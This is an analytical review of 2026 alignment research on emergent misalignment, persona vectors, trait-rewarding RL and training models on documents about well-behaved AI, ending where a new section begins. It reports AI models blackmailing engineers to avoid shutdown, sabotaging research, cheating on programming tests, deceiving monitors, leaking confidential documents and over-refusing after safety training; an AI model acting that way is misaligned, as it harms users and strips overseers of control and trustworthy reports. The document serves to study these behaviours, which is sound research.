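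Models stayed at the Assistant's end of the axis in conversations about coding, but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one test, models that had moved further were more likely to answer a harmful request, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone doesn't determine how a model behaves, since angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant.

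To keep a model near the Assistant's end, Lu and colleagues measure its position along the axis, and raise this to a minimum, *τ*, whenever it falls below. If *h* is the activity in one layer and *v* is the axis, with length 1, the new activity is

*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

For example, if the position *h*·*v* is 3 and *τ* is 5, the formula adds 2*v* and the position becomes 5. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. Applying the formula reduced harmful replies to prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering the model's scores on tests of ability.

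Nadaf ran the experiment that best separates the persona account from a rival. On the inference account, which is close to the one Marks and colleagues defend, bad training data are evidence about who is speaking. On the rival accumulation account, training pushes the weights in whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour. If the inference account is right, a fixed number of bad examples should do more damage when they cover several subjects, because someone who gives bad advice on many subjects is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives bad advice on only one.

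Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, read identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. When he removed this difference throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random part of the activity of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to a model that had not been trained on bad advice produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Spreading the bad examples over four subjects also increased misalignment, as the inference account implies.

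These results come from one model. Removing the difference also stopped the model from picking up the narrow bad behaviour, so the fall to zero may be partly because it learned little from the bad data. This problem doesn't affect the increase from spreading the examples.

### Which results did anyone predict?

Most of the evidence predates the post by Marks and colleagues, so it could have shaped the account as well as supporting it. Critics have argued that the account would have fitted the opposite results just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless or badly taught programmers, and hardly any from saboteurs. If the models trained on it had merely become sloppy, someone could have said that the persona account predicted this.

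The calculation supports this objection. Suppose the starting probabilities had been 0.90 for careful, 0.0999 for careless and 0.0001 for malicious, with everything else as before. After one flaw, the probability of carelessness is 0.84 and that of malice is still under 0.01. The rule now predicts a careless programmer instead of a malicious one, so its prediction depends on starting probabilities that nobody has measured.

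Defenders of the account have two reasonable replies. First, malice only has to become more likely, and in this example it becomes 84 times as likely. Emergent misalignment is also a rise from a very low rate, not a complete change of character. Second, the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, since the model is asked for something simple and puts in a flaw for no apparent reason. Some related results are also harder to explain away. For example, it is hard to imagine anyone using the account to predict that training on archaic bird names would make a model more modern.

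Still, one finding by Tan and colleagues suggests how uncertain the rule can be in practice. They trained models to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. This too caused some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. They suggest that the training data seemed to come from somebody with bad intentions. Perhaps models associate such answers with people who are trying to annoy others, but anyone asked in advance what sort of person likes bad recorder music would probably have said an eccentric. The persona account would have more easily explained the models becoming harmlessly eccentric.

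The remedy is to work out which character an example suggests before training on it. *Persona vectors* did something like this. It measured how strongly samples from a large set of real conversations activated the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then trained models on the samples with the highest and lowest readings. Samples that strongly activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophantic models. Some of the samples looked innocent to people and to a model that checked them. This is a real forecast, and it is more reliable than asking ourselves what sort of person would say something. Claude Opus 5.5 did poorly when Hunter and colleagues gave it only a description to forecast from.

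### Results that fit less well

The rule mentions only the input, the answer and the characters who might have given it, but Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method also matters. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code by two methods. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, produced 0.3% misaligned answers. Low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, produced 3.4%.

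Their explanation is that a small addition to the model can't easily store the details of when and how to write insecure code, so becoming a generally bad character is the easiest way to make the examples more likely. Full fine-tuning has enough room to learn the narrow behaviour by itself. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes related work which found that training lowers the loss faster by adjusting persona vectors than by learning a narrow behaviour. The persona is still a cause in this explanation, but the original rule must also consider whether adopting the character the examples suggest is the easiest way to fit them.

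Drake and Eberstadt also tried pushing models away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in one with 7 billion. Pushing in a random direction didn't increase them. Anthropic's remedy suggests a possible reason. If adding the evil vector means training no longer needs to make the model worse, subtracting it may mean training has to change the model more to compensate. But developers who knew only that a bad persona causes bad behaviour might well have tried to suppress it during training and made the model worse.

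The form of the training text also affects how values generalise. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) confirmed in four open models that adding features for deception, sarcasm and similar traits can cause misalignment in up to 62% of answers. Fine-tuning on related documents written by people didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same content did. The persona account can explain part of this difference, because a villain's words in a document aren't the Assistant's and so are little evidence of its character. However, Vetter's group think the cause may instead be the phrasing of model-written text, which would have little to do with character. Training on human-written answers presented as the Assistant's would help to separate these explanations.

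Even the security-course result doesn't always hold. In Nadaf's model, training on insecure code produced between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers, while training on the same code with an educational purpose produced between 4.5% and 8.0%, the reverse of what the rule predicts. Nadaf did find that the first step of training pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more when the code had no educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both had in common. An ordinary friendly chat pushed the model in that direction more than either did. Intent therefore had an effect in this model, but one too small to show in its behaviour.

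Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical of the whole phenomenon. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and the model then stayed well behaved even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao's group made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The difference in length may therefore explain the lasting recovery, which a believer in personas might have attributed to the Assistant returning to its normal character. They also found that internal changes others had reported as signs of misalignment didn't consistently accompany it.

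This raises doubts about claims that a model recovers quickly and for good, but it doesn't refute emergent misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Wang and colleagues had found that 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and it would be worth checking whether that improvement lasts under similar controls.

The idea that bad training produces one bad character may also be too simple. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned one model on six sets of bad data and found that the resulting models had distinctly different personas and differed in how reliably they described themselves. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training can damage a model's ability to keep characters apart, as well as move the Assistant towards a worse one. A model damaged in this way might behave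 badly without adopting a particular character, and giving it a better character to play might not help.

### When is an odd answer only a mistake?

Language models make mistakes that no person would make. They have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 while doing advanced mathematics. Marks and colleagues attribute most such behaviour to limited ability. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right answer. In either case, the author could still be trying to write a believable character. Only behaviour comparable to the author using the number as a coded message to readers would count against the persona account.

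This distinction is sensible, but it could protect the account from almost any evidence. If we take human-like behaviour as evidence that the model is playing a character, and explain any other behaviour as playing the character badly, then no behaviour could count against the account. Explaining a behaviour this way requires separate evidence that the model lacks the ability to play the character well.

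One example in the post shows the difficulty. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, then began its answer by saying that it was incorrect. The model could clearly do the arithmetic. Marks and colleagues suggest that it treats such questions as tricks and the Assistant as knowledgeable, but fails to combine the two. That may be right, and they could test it by asking the question in forms that don't look like tricks.

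A similar test would work for other mistakes. Suppose a model compares two decimals incorrectly as the Assistant but correctly when it writes a maths teacher's lines in a story. It has the ability, so the account would need another explanation for the Assistant's error. Limited ability should also become a less common explanation as models improve, so strange behaviour in a very capable model is better evidence against the account than the same behaviour in a weak one.

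### What else might be in control?

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does, and discuss several possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth" (a monster from horror fiction) with alien goals of its own, and it plays the Assistant only while that serves them. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, training might have produced a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play.

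They give an example of how such a mechanism could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob is telling the truth as far as he knows, but his answer still misleads the user. Researchers could check whether a lie detector that works on dishonest characters also flags the switch. If it didn't, monitoring the Assistant's honesty would miss this kind of deception.

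Some evidence shows that post-training affects more than what the Assistant says. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide between a task the model likes and one it strongly dislikes. When the model completed the message, the coin landed on the side for the task it likes 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of this experiment, the base model gave the two results roughly equal probability. The shoggoth view can explain this difference as the network having preferences of its own, and the operating-system view can explain it as the Assistant's traits leaking into other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which view is right.

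The internal evidence may also be biased. Researchers can interpret features that come from human text more easily than features that a network developed during post-training, so they may keep finding personas because personas are what they can recognise. One study found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, but the method may have missed others, and even a small number could matter a great deal.

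The persona account could also become less accurate as developers use more RL. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a human character. Some critics expect long training on difficult tasks to distort the Assistant until it resembles no character in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen, but say the account didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when the use of RL grew a lot. Researchers could test that impression by saving copies of a model at several stages of RL, using persona vectors to forecast how each copy will respond to the same fine-tuning, and checking whether the forecasts are less accurate for the later copies.

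Even if the Assistant character did explain all of the model's behaviour, developers would still need to know which character they had trained. A sincerely helpful character and a patient deceiver would give the same approved answers in training, so developers couldn't use those answers to tell them apart. On the persona account, which of the two training produces depends on what the model had already learned about such characters from text.

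## Does rewarding good behaviour in one domain improve it in others?

In the best experiment so far, OpenAI rewarded a model for behaving well in conversations about health, and the model then cheated less at programming and did better on several tests of honesty. The researchers showed that the improvement depended on what they rewarded, but not what had changed inside the model. In some other experiments, training a model to be better in one way has made it worse in another.

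### Fifteen traits and 5% of the training

Emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of bad training can have broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, asked whether a small amount of good training could do the same. They chose fifteen traits to reward and tested seven of them directly. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the first score in each pair is for a model without this training.

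| Trait | What the model should do | Score without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Claim no more than the evidence supports | 0.37 → 0.54 |
| Metacognitive transparency | Show its assumptions, doubts and corrections | 0.32 → 0.47 |
| Corrigibility | Accept correction, redirection and shutdown | 0.26 → 0.47 |
| Downside-aware planning | Notice hazards early and prefer reversible steps | 0.37 → 0.58 |
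| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protect the weaker party | 0.50 → 0.72 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Prefer open criteria to rank and prestige | 0.52 → 0.75 |
| Universalizable fairness | Use standards that would seem fair if the parties swapped places | 0.53 → 0.76 |
| Human-protective helpfulness | Solve problems without harming or degrading people | not tested |
| Option-preserving patience | Consider delayed effects and keep options open | not tested |
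| Constraint-honest pragmatism | Pursue the goal without quietly breaking rules | not tested |
| Situational attunement | Fit its help to the user's real circumstances | not tested |
| De-escalatory firmness | Stay calm in a conflict without giving in | not tested |
| Dense usefulness | Be useful within tight limits on length and format | not tested |
| Bounded initiative | Move vague tasks forward in steps people can review | not tested |
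| Controlled exploration | Consider different options, then settle on one | not tested |

A language model wrote the training conversations. For each one, it received a description of a trait and of one of twelve domains: health, education, business, engineering, law, scientific research, mathematics, national security, AI research, creative writing, art and music, and games. The researchers asked for situations in which neither general helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be good enough, and each conversation came with its own marking criteria. In one, a director about to show visitors round a warehouse wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter, which would mean changing their software while most of them are working. The model being trained gets credit for finding a way that doesn't change the software, or for updating only a few robots that are charging and planning how to undo the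 change.

The researchers then gave two copies of a model the same amount of RL. The baseline copy trained only on OpenAI's standard RL data, and the other trained on the same data with 5% replaced by trait conversations. The trait-trained model's average score on the seven traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607. This is unsurprising because the test conversations were like the ones in training.

The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 public and internal evaluations that weren't built from the trait conversations, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. That many comparisons will usually produce a few large differences by chance. After a correction for this, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

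The paper's error bars show variation between samples from each model, not how much two runs of the same training would differ. Zhao and colleagues found that small models can turn out quite differently when only the seed changes, so it would be worth repeating both runs a few times.

### From health to programming

Because the training covered twelve domains, many of the evaluations would have covered subjects that were also in the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained two more models on narrower sets of conversations. They left trait conversations about health and science out of one model's training, and it still made similar gains on tests of medical and mental-health advice.

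The other was trained only on health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points, and 14 of the improvements were significant. One evaluation got significantly worse. The largest reported gain was on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A gain on a general test of misalignment, from 0.840 to 0.877, could easily have been due to chance.

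The programming result is the most impressive of these, because a conversation about symptoms has so little in common with a rigged programming task. But 0.400 is still a poor score, too low to trust the model to program unsupervised.

### Was the reward responsible?

The trait conversations involved difficult situations with conflicting interests, and practice with them might improve a model whatever the graders rewarded. To test this, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations from all twelve domains, but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas training with the trait reward had significantly improved results on seven of them.

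This is the most informative control in the study because it changes the suspected cause but keeps the conversations the same. However, a model may learn more from marking criteria written for each conversation than from a general score, whatever the criteria are about. Rewarding the model for meeting equally detailed criteria about prose style would show whether the content of the criteria matters. Repeating the helpfulness control with health conversations alone would also be useful, since the health-only model provides the best evidence of transfer.

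A model can also do well on many safety tests by refusing to answer. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On a test of how models handle users who depend on them emotionally, refusals rose from 7% to 40%. In everyday conversations they rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is low but might still annoy a lot of users.

The researchers therefore compared only the cases in which neither model refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. More frequent refusals therefore don't explain most of the gains, but they may have contributed to some of them. The average gain was 20 points on the seven evaluations that tested the traits the model had been rewarded for, but only 6 on the other 13. Scores on two of those 13, which test for scheming and for deception in written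 reasoning, changed by less than half a point.

Another possibility is that training made the model more careful in general. The model also improved by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 points on realistic software engineering. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the training did not harm the model's abilities, but the figures also fit this explanation. A careful model would check its facts, notice dangers and write better programs even if it had no concern for anyone. Researchers could separate carefulness from concern for others by giving the model tasks where careful work would serve a harmful purpose.

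### Did the model just get better at being tested?

If the model had only learned to behave well when it recognised a test, it should not have improved on requests from real users. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points, so the gain on the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5.

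The improvement on real requests is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. But the difference between 3.6 and 11.5 is what we would expect if part of the gain depended on recognising tests. The difference may instead have another cause, such as ordinary requests leaving less room for improvement. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled out evaluation awareness.

They also checked whether the model had become better at hiding misbehaviour. A second model, the monitor, read the trait-trained model's reasoning and tried to spot misbehaviour. Its score was the proportion of bad cases it caught multiplied by the proportion of good cases it cleared, so a monitor that got 90% of each right would score 0.81. The monitor scored higher with the trait-trained model than with the baseline on all three tests, rising from 0.740 to 0.907 on the scheming test.

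These tests also gave somewhat different results for conduct. On the scheming test, misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 39%, although the scores hardly changed when the researchers left out refusals. On the impossible programming tasks, it fell only from 49.7% to 47.3%, although the other measure of cheating improved a lot. Any single figure for the training's benefit therefore depends on how the researchers scored the answers.

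### How well does the improvement last?

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to undo the training in two ways. The first was to add prompts telling the models to give bad medical advice. The baseline's average score on five health and mental-health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Prompts asking for careful advice helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't just become less responsive to instructions.

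They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which often causes emergent misalignment. The trait-trained model's score on one health test fell almost as much as the comparison model's (0.31 versus 0.35), but its score on a set of alignment questions fell much less (0.07 versus 0.46).

The comparison model in this test had received no RL, and the researchers acknowledge that any long period of RL might make a model's habits harder to change. They already had a model with the same amount of standard RL. Fine-tuning that model on the same advice would show how much of the resistance came from the traits.

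In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had learned from documents about well-behaved AI systems lacked this resistance, and all of them became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Rewards may therefore produce more durable behaviour than documents do, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

### Does aligned behaviour have only a few dimensions?

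Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that aligned behaviour may be "relatively low-dimensional", meaning that a few underlying tendencies affect how a model does on many tests. If honesty is one of them, a model that learns not to invent clinical trials might also stop faking the results of its programs.

If some models are better aligned in general, a model that ranks high on one evaluation should tend to rank high on others. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, the average rank correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. If we assume for simplicity that each score combines a shared tendency, which matters equally in every evaluation, with something specific to that evaluation, the shared tendency would explain about 11% of the differences between models on a typical evaluation.

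The average correlation was higher than chance would produce. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the average was between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials. But the original average fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for the models' general ability. Even two evaluations of reward hacking did not correlate strongly with each other.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found a much stronger pattern. It tested 24 models from nine companies on 37 kinds of behaviour, and the average correlation was 0.54. One factor accounted for 60% of the variation. However, models' scores on that factor correlated at 0.72 with a measure of general ability, and self-preservation was almost unrelated to the factor.

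They also point out that developers may train for many kinds of good behaviour at once. A school whose pupils do well in both French and chemistry may just have good teachers in both, in which case more French lessons won't improve chemistry results. Differences in effort between companies might also explain why the correlation is so much higher here than among models from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI's training experiment is better evidence for shared tendencies because it rewarded good behaviour in one domain and tested whether behaviour improved in others. But if it succeeded because honesty matters in every test, the tests were less out-of-distribution than they looked. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this caveat but say it is also part of their central hypothesis.

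That reply is reasonable, but it limits what we can conclude. The more the tests resemble the training, the less evidence they give about situations that call for something else. A model that is honest about medicine and programming might still resist giving up control of a company's payroll. We also can't credit the hypothesis with predicting the health-only result, because Jagadeesh and colleagues write on OpenAI's blog that the result was "initially surprising" and partly inspired the study.

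A stricter test would train a separate model on each trait. If there is only one underlying tendency, the gain on test *j* from training on trait *i* should be roughly

gain(*i*, *j*) = *a*(*i*) × *b*(*j*)

where *a* is how strongly the trait affects the tendency and *b* is how strongly the test depends on it. Suppose that training on truthfulness improves a cheating test by 10 points and a flattery test by 5, and that training on fairness improves the cheating test by 4. Fairness should then improve the flattery test by 2. If it made flattery worse, there would have to be at least one more dimension.

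In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained four fairly small models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They then used another model's internal activity to sort a larger collection of values into four groups: relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society and professional integrity. These groups were better than two existing classifications at predicting which values have similar effects in training. This makes a single dimension of goodness less likely, although the researchers chose the number of groups themselves.

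Descriptions of the values barely predicted how training on one would affect another, with a correlation of 0.05. The best method based on the model's internal activity reached 0.45. Two values that sound alike may therefore be largely unrelated in a model, and we can't tell from a list of fifteen admirable traits how many underlying tendencies produce them.

Jagadeesh and colleagues could also use the model's internal activity to measure how unfamiliar OpenAI's tests were. They could calculate the distance from their health conversations to each evaluation, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* does for harmful training data, and check whether the gains shrink with distance.

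### Similar experiments and contrary results

The closest parallel is *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on 500 good answers about either harassment or illegal acts, along with 500 ordinary helpful ones. Harmful answers on a general safety test fell by at least 56 percentage points. The models also improved in categories the researchers had removed from the training data. An earlier forum experiment, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, found a similar effect after training on good answers about bioethics.

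The good answers came in four versions, based on different ethical theories. Models fine-tuned on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, agreed more with consequentialist statements and less with statements about absolute duties. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning evoked particular ethical characters, not just a generic good assistant. This fits the persona account. But learning to refuse can greatly improve a model that has never refused anything, so the fall in harmful answers is weaker evidence about subtler behaviour, such as admitting a mistake.

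Other experiments found unwelcome effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to have a good character. The training reduced harmful answers to dangerous requests disguised as maths problems from 8.1% to at most 1.4%. None of the trained versions became egregiously misaligned, but their rate of subtly misaligned answers to other questions rose from 1% to between 15% and 40.5%, depending on how the researchers had presented the rules. In one example, two of the versions sent confidential documents to an outside address, which the original model declined to do.

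Training on one admirable quality can also weaken another. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained a model to be compassionate towards animals, then found that further training in general helpfulness reduced this compassion, while training in programming preserved it. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which making models warmer also made them more sycophantic and more prone to errors. By contrast, OpenAI's trait-trained model became less sycophantic, perhaps because the traits it was trained on included truthfulness and firmness as well as concern for people.

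Good conduct in conversation may also fail to carry over to action. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it carried out tasks. OpenAI's model, however, improved on some tests that involve using tools, though it still behaved deceptively in 68% of cases on one of them, down from 91%.

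### A model that reviews its own answers

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tries to prevent narrow training from spoiling a model's conduct by adding what he calls a "conscience" step. A frozen copy of the original model asks whether the motive, reasoning and result behind an answer are ethical. If they aren't, the method finds an ethical alternative and trains the model to prefer it. The total loss is

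loss = task loss + 0.1 × preference loss

where the second part is large when the model still favours the unethical answer.

Kolář tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model, while fine-tuning it to hack code. A larger model then gave its answers to 24 unrelated questions a score out of 100. The model with the conscience step scored 91, compared with 85 for one without it and 90 for the best of four rival methods. It learned the coding task just as well. Training only on good answers, with no bad ones for comparison, didn't work, so the contrast seems important to the method.

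The six-point difference may mean less than it seems, because the judge often gave 85 or 90 to harmless answers it merely disagreed with. The conscience step also did not detect a "sleeper agent" (a model that behaves badly only after a trigger) until the trigger had appeared.

Kolář argues that if the original model is ethical, each stronger model will be too, "by induction". Mathematical induction requires every step to hold. If each round of training had a 2% chance of introducing a fault that the reviewer missed, the chance of getting through 20 rounds without one would be about 67%. The word "emergent" is a little misleading, since the method finds bad answers and trains the model not to give them.

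### What one can say instead of "it emerges"

Someone who has read these studies doesn't need to say that good values will emerge from RL. They could say this:

Using 5% of a model's RL to reward honest, cautious and correctable answers will improve the model's results on about four in five tests of its conduct, including tests on subjects the 5% didn't cover. Rewarding only helpfulness in the same conversations will not have this effect.

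Another company could refute this claim by repeating the experiment with its own model. Developers can also learn from the claim what to change if they want a different result. It doesn't cover which tests will get worse, how the model behaves when nobody could check, or whether the improvement would last through much more RL for other purposes.

For a fuller explanation, researchers would need to find what the reward changes inside the model. One candidate is the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in GPT-4o. If the trait reward works by weakening a similar feature, that feature should be less active in the trait-trained model, and restoring it should bring back both the cheating at programming and the bad medical advice. If only the bad medical advice returned, honesty about medicine and honesty about programming would probably depend on different things.

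## Does teaching a model about good values make it act on them?

Sometimes it does. In several experiments published in 2026, models that had read about well-behaved AI systems, or had practised explaining ethical choices, behaved better in situations unlike those in their training. In others, models learned to describe and endorse values but then acted against them. What models saw in later training seems to matter at least as much as what they had read.

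### Stories about AI systems that behave well

A lot of what people write about AI concerns machines that deceive or overthrow their makers. A model that learns from this writing might expect AI systems to behave badly, and then behave badly itself when told it is one. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a direct test of this idea, in which researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and changed only the material about AI.

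The researchers began with 2,671 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one, a model designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current model's own. For each question, other models wrote nearly 3,000 documents in which an AI in a similar position takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included news articles, research papers and film plots. The researchers also set aside 1,503 questions based on a textbook and had no documents written for them.

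| Material about AI in training | Misaligned choices, questions with documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on the questions without documents. But those questions had the same format and covered similar themes, so this shows generalisation only to closely related questions. Guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the first row doesn't show that ordinary text gives models a strong expectation of bad behaviour.

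All the models then had the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. If models simply imitated the AI described in their training text, it should have stayed the worst. The researchers suggest that post-training may more easily remove a kind of behaviour that the model already represents clearly.

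### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with these documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on none. All three then had fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or exaggerate the documents' effect.

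On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than before. That order did not hold across seven conversation-based tests. On five of them, the two models trained on documents scored about the same. On the other two, the model with the good examples was less inclined to blackmail people, but the one with the bad examples scored better on concern for human well-being. In agentic tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a task, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

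Both models that had read documents did at least as well as the third on every conversation test. Reading about AI misconduct seems to have helped them, whether or not the AI in the story gave in to temptation. OpenAI suggests that the documents made the subject more prominent in the model, which then learned good behaviour more easily during RL. This could be tested with documents that discuss AI safety but never show an AI making a choice. If these documents helped as much, the moral of the stories wouldn't be the cause.

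The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. They agree on questions close to the documents. The effect disappeared on other kinds of test in the other study, but *Alignment Pretraining* doesn't include those kinds of test, and it acknowledges that its models were too weak for agentic tasks.

### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

In invented scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to find the cause of this behaviour and remove it.

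The researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour, the training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third, because nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations without tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar agentic situation treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in that story would. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

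To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers generated scenarios much like the ones in the test and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated the transcripts with an added instruction, such as one telling the model to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The model did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, but in the new ones it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. Training on the best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Increasing the data from about 29 million to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

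The most surprising result came from training on conversations in which the user, not the model, faced a dilemma. The user might ask whether to get round a safety rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens that resembled the test.

The advice data also improved the model's behaviour more in other situations. In Anthropic's automated audits, which cover many of these, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on scenarios like the test brought no improvement. This is a serious drawback of training close to a test, because if blackmail is a symptom of a wider problem, the company has removed the symptom it was using to detect that problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests,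 but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action. One of their controls partly supports this. Claude had drafted each piece of advice, then rewritten it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. Training on the first drafts instead resulted in a misbehaviour rate of 19% rather than 1%, so conversations about dilemmas weren't enough by themselves.

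But rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, such as making them more cautious or more respectful of human authority. Researchers could keep the recommendations and replace the ethical reasons with equally long practical ones, such as the chance of getting caught. If that worked equally well, the model would have learned from the thoroughness of the answers rather than the ethics.

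Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* provides some independent support. It describes training Gemini 3 Flash on single answers to people asking for advice about difficult situations. The model improved at least mildly on four tests unlike its training, including one based on the blackmail scenarios and one in which another model played a patient who tried to get a therapist to agree with their delusions. The researchers warn that some of their training made the model worse at using tools, so it could do better on an agentic test just because it was no longer able to do something harmful, such as send a threatening email.

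### Documents about Claude's constitution

In work closer to the story experiments, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also trained base models on fictional stories about admirable AI systems, along with blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents discussing the company's constitution. Few of the stories involved anything like blackmail. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts. After some ordinary conversational training, the best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

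A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check for this, the researchers compared many versions of the model and found that versions that recalled the constitution better also tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail people less. This is encouraging, but the versions with better recall had generally been trained on more text, so the correlation doesn't show that better recall caused the better behaviour.

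They also tested whether the benefit survives RL. They ran RL aimed at harmlessness on four copies of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. Those three behaved better than the fourth at the start and throughout. However, this RL rewarded the sort of conduct that the documents recommend, so the result is weaker evidence about RL that rewards only correct programs. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

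### One set of examples, two lessons

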